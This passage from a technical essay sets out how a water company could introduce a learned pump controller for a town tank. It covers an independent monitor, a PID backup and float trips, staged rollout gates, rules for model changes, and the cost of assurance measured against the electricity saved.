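Most operators would leave the float switch unchanged and let the learned controller run the pump, which is the second situation in TR 5469. This largely frees the controller from the strictest demands, as long as the safety case does not rely on it. Calling it "ordinary control" is not enough to exempt it, because IEC's draft applies to safety-related control systems as well as protection systems. The draft exempts a single system that can achieve a tolerable risk by itself only if the required integrity is below SIL 1.

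The requirements then fall on the equipment around the controller. The float switch near the rim can't protect against the tank running empty, so the monitor and backup must. Suppose an empty tank would leave the fire brigade without water, and the operator accepts this at most once in 100 years. If the learned controller drives the level towards the lower limit once in 11 years, the lowest rate designers may assume for ordinary control under IEC 61511, the monitor and backup may fail on about one in nine of these occasions. This is a looser requirement than SIL 1. If the learned controller does it once a year, they may fail on only one occasion in 100, which is the strict end of SIL 1. The monitor and backup are then a safety function and must meet the standard, although the learned controller still doesn't have to.

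They must also be independent of the learned controller. The draft of Part 3, IEC's software requirements, has an annex on preventing programs on one computer from interfering with each other in memory and timing. For one tank, buying a second computer is probably cheaper than proving that the programs can't interfere.

A controller that is exempt from most of IEC 61508 may still count as a safety component under EU law, because the two definitions differ. The operator could argue that the floats and the backup prevent a malfunction from endangering anyone, but should settle that legal question before buying the controller.

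### A specification for the tank

The specification below gives the learned controller one task. The thresholds in the specification and in the stage gates that follow are illustrative, and a real plant would have to derive its own.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task | In normal running, set the pump's flow so that it uses less electricity per cubic metre than under the PID loop |
| Operating envelope | Level between 1.50 and 3.50 m; demand up to 0.045 cubic metres a second; the two level sensors agree within 4 cm; the pump stops within 20 seconds in a weekly test |
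| Learned controller | One frozen network, which reads the level, demand and pump flow and outputs one command every 10 seconds |
| Monitor | Fixed rules on a separate computer; hands over to the backup outside the envelope, and immediately at 1.12 or 3.88 m |
| Backup controller | The existing PID loop, with its integral term limited |
| Independent trip | A float at 3.93 m cuts the pump's power; a float at 1.07 m forces full speed |
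| Log | Every measurement and command, the controller in charge, the network's version and the reason for each takeover |
| Model changes | Every new version returns to shadow mode |
| Owner | A named manager who approves each stage and answers for the envelope |

The task leaves out restarting the pump after a power cut, diagnosing faults and filling the tank when electricity is cheap. Each of these would need its own envelope and tests. The demand limit is slightly below the pump's capacity, so within the envelope the pump can always raise the tank level, though at worst by only half a millimetre a second.

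An envelope is useful only if something enforces it. The road-vehicle standard ISO 8800 requires engineers to document the conditions under which an AI component can operate safely and to demonstrate that the vehicle enforces those boundaries while driving, according to Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026). The tank's monitor likewise enforces its envelope by checking demand, sensor agreement and pump condition as well as the level.

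The monitor has two sets of level limits, as is common on spacecraft. Bajwa's *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems* recommends yellow and red limits for each measured quantity, and a persistence time, which is how long a reading must stay beyond a limit before the system responds. The delay keeps the system from reacting to sensor noise, which sent the Kepler space telescope into safe mode several times.

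The tank's monitor acts on the first reading at the red limits of 1.12 and 3.88 m, because waiting for a second would narrow the range by another 5 cm at each end. The yellow limits of 1.50 and 3.50 m leave room for it to wait for two readings and then phase in the PID loop's command over a minute. In the worst case at the upper yellow limit, sensor error adds 2 cm, the two control periods add 10 cm and the slowing pump adds 15 cm. The level then stops at 3.77 m, 11 cm below the red limit.

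The two floats share nothing with the level sensors or either computer. Each is set with a margin of 5 cm for the pump's response and 2 cm for its own error. The lower float may occasionally act just before the backup would have, which does no harm because both would run the pump at full speed. After the upper float cuts the power, only the PID loop and the lower float can run the pump again at 3.50 m. The learned controller needs the owner's approval first.

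CISA recommends that logs identify the AI separately from other machines and from human users. If the log recorded only "pump set to 40%", an investigator could not tell whether the command came from the network, the PID loop or an operator.

The system needs an owner because responsibility is easily lost between the supplier, the engineers who trained the network, the operators and the water company. The owner must approve every step up in autonomy. Any operator may switch off the learned controller without asking, whereas the operators in Yokkaichi phoned a colleague first.

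### Stage gates

| Stage | Entry test | Withdrawal test | Return path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode, 30 days | No broken limit in 300 varied simulated fires or on the test bench | A command outside the pump's range, or more than 26 late commands | Back to the simulator; the PID loop has run the pump throughout |
| Advisory mode, 30 days | Engineers can explain every large disagreement, and the monitor would never have taken over | Operators reject two recommendations in a week as unsafe | An operator switches the pump to the PID loop; back to shadow mode |
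| Limited closed loop, 5 days with an engineer present | Operators rejected no more than two recommendations as unsafe; ten forced handovers and a test of each float succeed | A takeover at a red limit, or a real level more than 20 cm from the virtual tank's after an hour | The monitor or engineer hands over to the PID loop; back to shadow mode |
| Supervised closed loop, 140 days | No red takeover in the limited stage; operators pass takeover drills | A red takeover, three yellow ones in a week, or failure to show that electricity use is at most 1% worse | The PID loop takes over; back to the limited stage once engineers know the cause |
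| Unattended | 2,640 hours in control without a red takeover; electricity use at most 1% worse, with 95% confidence; the PID loop has already run the tank unattended for three months | A red takeover, a float trip, a lost sensor or no reply from the engineer on call | The PID loop runs the tank until someone arrives; back to the supervised stage |

The advisory stage is a weak test for this tank. The operator receives advice every 15 minutes, but the controller will later send a command every 10 seconds, so good advice doesn't show that the controller will be stable at the faster rate. The advisory stage does let operators learn what the controller usually does and object before it acts.

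In the limited stage, the learned controller's command must stay within 0.01 cubic metres a second of the PID loop's. The supervised stage removes this restriction. The two controllers alternate for the first 60 days, which provides the 30 pairs of days for the electricity comparison and 720 hours under the learned controller. The learned controller then runs for the remaining 80 days, adding 1,920 hours.

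After 2,640 hours without a red takeover, the rule of three excludes rates above about one per 880 hours. If the chance that the monitor or backup has a design flaw is one in 1,000, the two-channel bound gives at most one dangerous failure in about 100 years, not counting faults in shared parts. The one-in-1,000 figure is a judgement that needs justification, and the 140 days should include the season with the highest demand.

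The PID loop must have run unattended before the learned controller can, because the plant falls back on the PID loop when something goes wrong. If the tank has always relied on an operator to notice leaks or restart the pump, the PID loop alone is not a sufficient fallback at night. The company can test this without any AI by leaving the control room empty while someone waits nearby. The three-month test may also show that the company can save the cost of a night shift without a learned controller.

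A step up requires meeting every entry condition and getting the owner's approval, while a step down requires only one withdrawal condition. The monitor can apply most of these conditions automatically. Engineers should avoid changing a threshold on the day the controller crosses it, because they can nearly always find a reason to exclude that case.

### Control of model changes

The rule for model changes has to define what counts as a change. New weights, a new input, a different cost function in training and a different way of filtering the level signal all count. A new pump also counts, because the monitor's limits depend on how quickly the pump stops.

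A retrained network with the same inputs, task and envelope can skip the advisory and limited stages, because the monitor's proof does not depend on the weights. It still needs 30 days in shadow mode and 140 days under supervision to build its own record. Any wider change goes through all five stages, and unattended running can begin only after 205 days.

Frequent retraining therefore reduces the time the tank can run unattended. The old version can keep running the tank while the new one is in shadow mode, so each retraining takes away 140 days of unattended running. With one retraining a year, the tank can run unattended for 225 days, and with two for only 85. CISA recommends continually updating AI models with new plant data, but this suits a fault-prediction program better than it suits a controller whose safety record restarts with each version. Engineers can still collect the data continually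 and retrain once a year, or when performance drops. If a new version performs poorly, the previous one can return to its former stage, provided the plant has not changed since.

IEC's draft scope for Part 3 of IEC 61508 sets requirements for organisations that modify safety-related software. In this design, those requirements would apply to the monitor if it counts as a safety function, but not to the network. A one-line change to the monitor deserves more scrutiny than a complete retraining of the network, because a faulty monitor can let any version of the network drive the level past its limits.

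### Cost, commercial pressure and a widening envelope

A minimal system may save too little to pay for its assurance. Suppose pumping takes 0.5 kWh per cubic metre and electricity costs €0.15 per kWh. Pumping the town's 1,728 cubic metres a day costs about €47,000 a year, so a 2% saving is worth about €950. If validation takes 40 engineer-days at €800 each, it costs €32,000 and pays for itself after 34 years, even without upkeep. Adding a task would barely help, because the envelope holds only 20 cubic metres, less than 17 minutes of average demand. Filling it every night with electricity that is €0.10 per kWh cheaper would save about €365 a year.

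The objection is correct for this tank, and the water company should keep its PID loop. To illustrate how to assess a business case, CISA uses a fictional AI system that predicts generator failures, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. A similar calculation for the tank would have ended the project before anyone trained a network.

The economics can improve when many plants share the cost. If 50 similar towns use the same network and each needs only five engineer-days of local tests, the total is €232,000, and the combined saving of about €47,000 a year repays it in roughly five years. This estimate assumes the tanks are similar enough for test evidence from one to apply to the others, and it still excludes upkeep. A minimal system limits what the controller may do, but it can still run a valuable process, and it makes more sense where one decision is worth a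 lot, as in a distillation column that uses large amounts of steam.

The word "viable" is also a problem because it can hide commercial pressure. It comes from "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release. Software companies often release such a version to learn from its users, but a waterworks should find faults before they can flood streets. *Minimum Viable Autonomy* shifts the emphasis from customers to capability, but a supplier can still call a controller viable because it is ready to sell. When money runs short, the second level sensor and the lower float are tempting to cut because they save no electricity.

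One reply is to define "viable" as passing the entry tests, with thresholds the owner fixed in advance. If the budget shrinks, engineers may reduce the task or stop at an earlier stage, but they may not remove a protection. The owner's bonus should not depend on the savings. Contract terms can also help. CISA recommends requiring suppliers to disclose the AI features in their products and let the operator decide when to disable them. It also wants suppliers to tell customers when they find signs that the AI could act inappropriately. None of this removes the pressure, but a manager who wants to skip a test would have to do so openly.

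The envelope also tends to widen after launch. Once a controller has worked for a year, people often ask to let it use the top of the tank, run a second pump or restart after a power cut. Each extension looks small, but by Antsaklis's measure it raises the level of autonomy, because the system has more goals or more uncertainty to handle, even if the operators' duties stay the same.

The operating conditions can change without anyone requesting a change. If the town's peak demand is 0.05 cubic metres a second and grows by 2% a year, it exceeds the pump's capacity after one year. At that peak, the water level falls by 36 cm an hour even with the pump at full speed, so the proof that the level stays above the lower limit no longer holds for any controller.

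Approval should therefore expire every year. The owner then compares the logged demand, pump tests and takeovers with the original specification rather than last year's version, and the PID loop keeps control until the owner signs again. Extensions go through all the stages. If peak demand has outgrown the pump, the company needs a larger pump or tank, because retraining the network won't add capacity.
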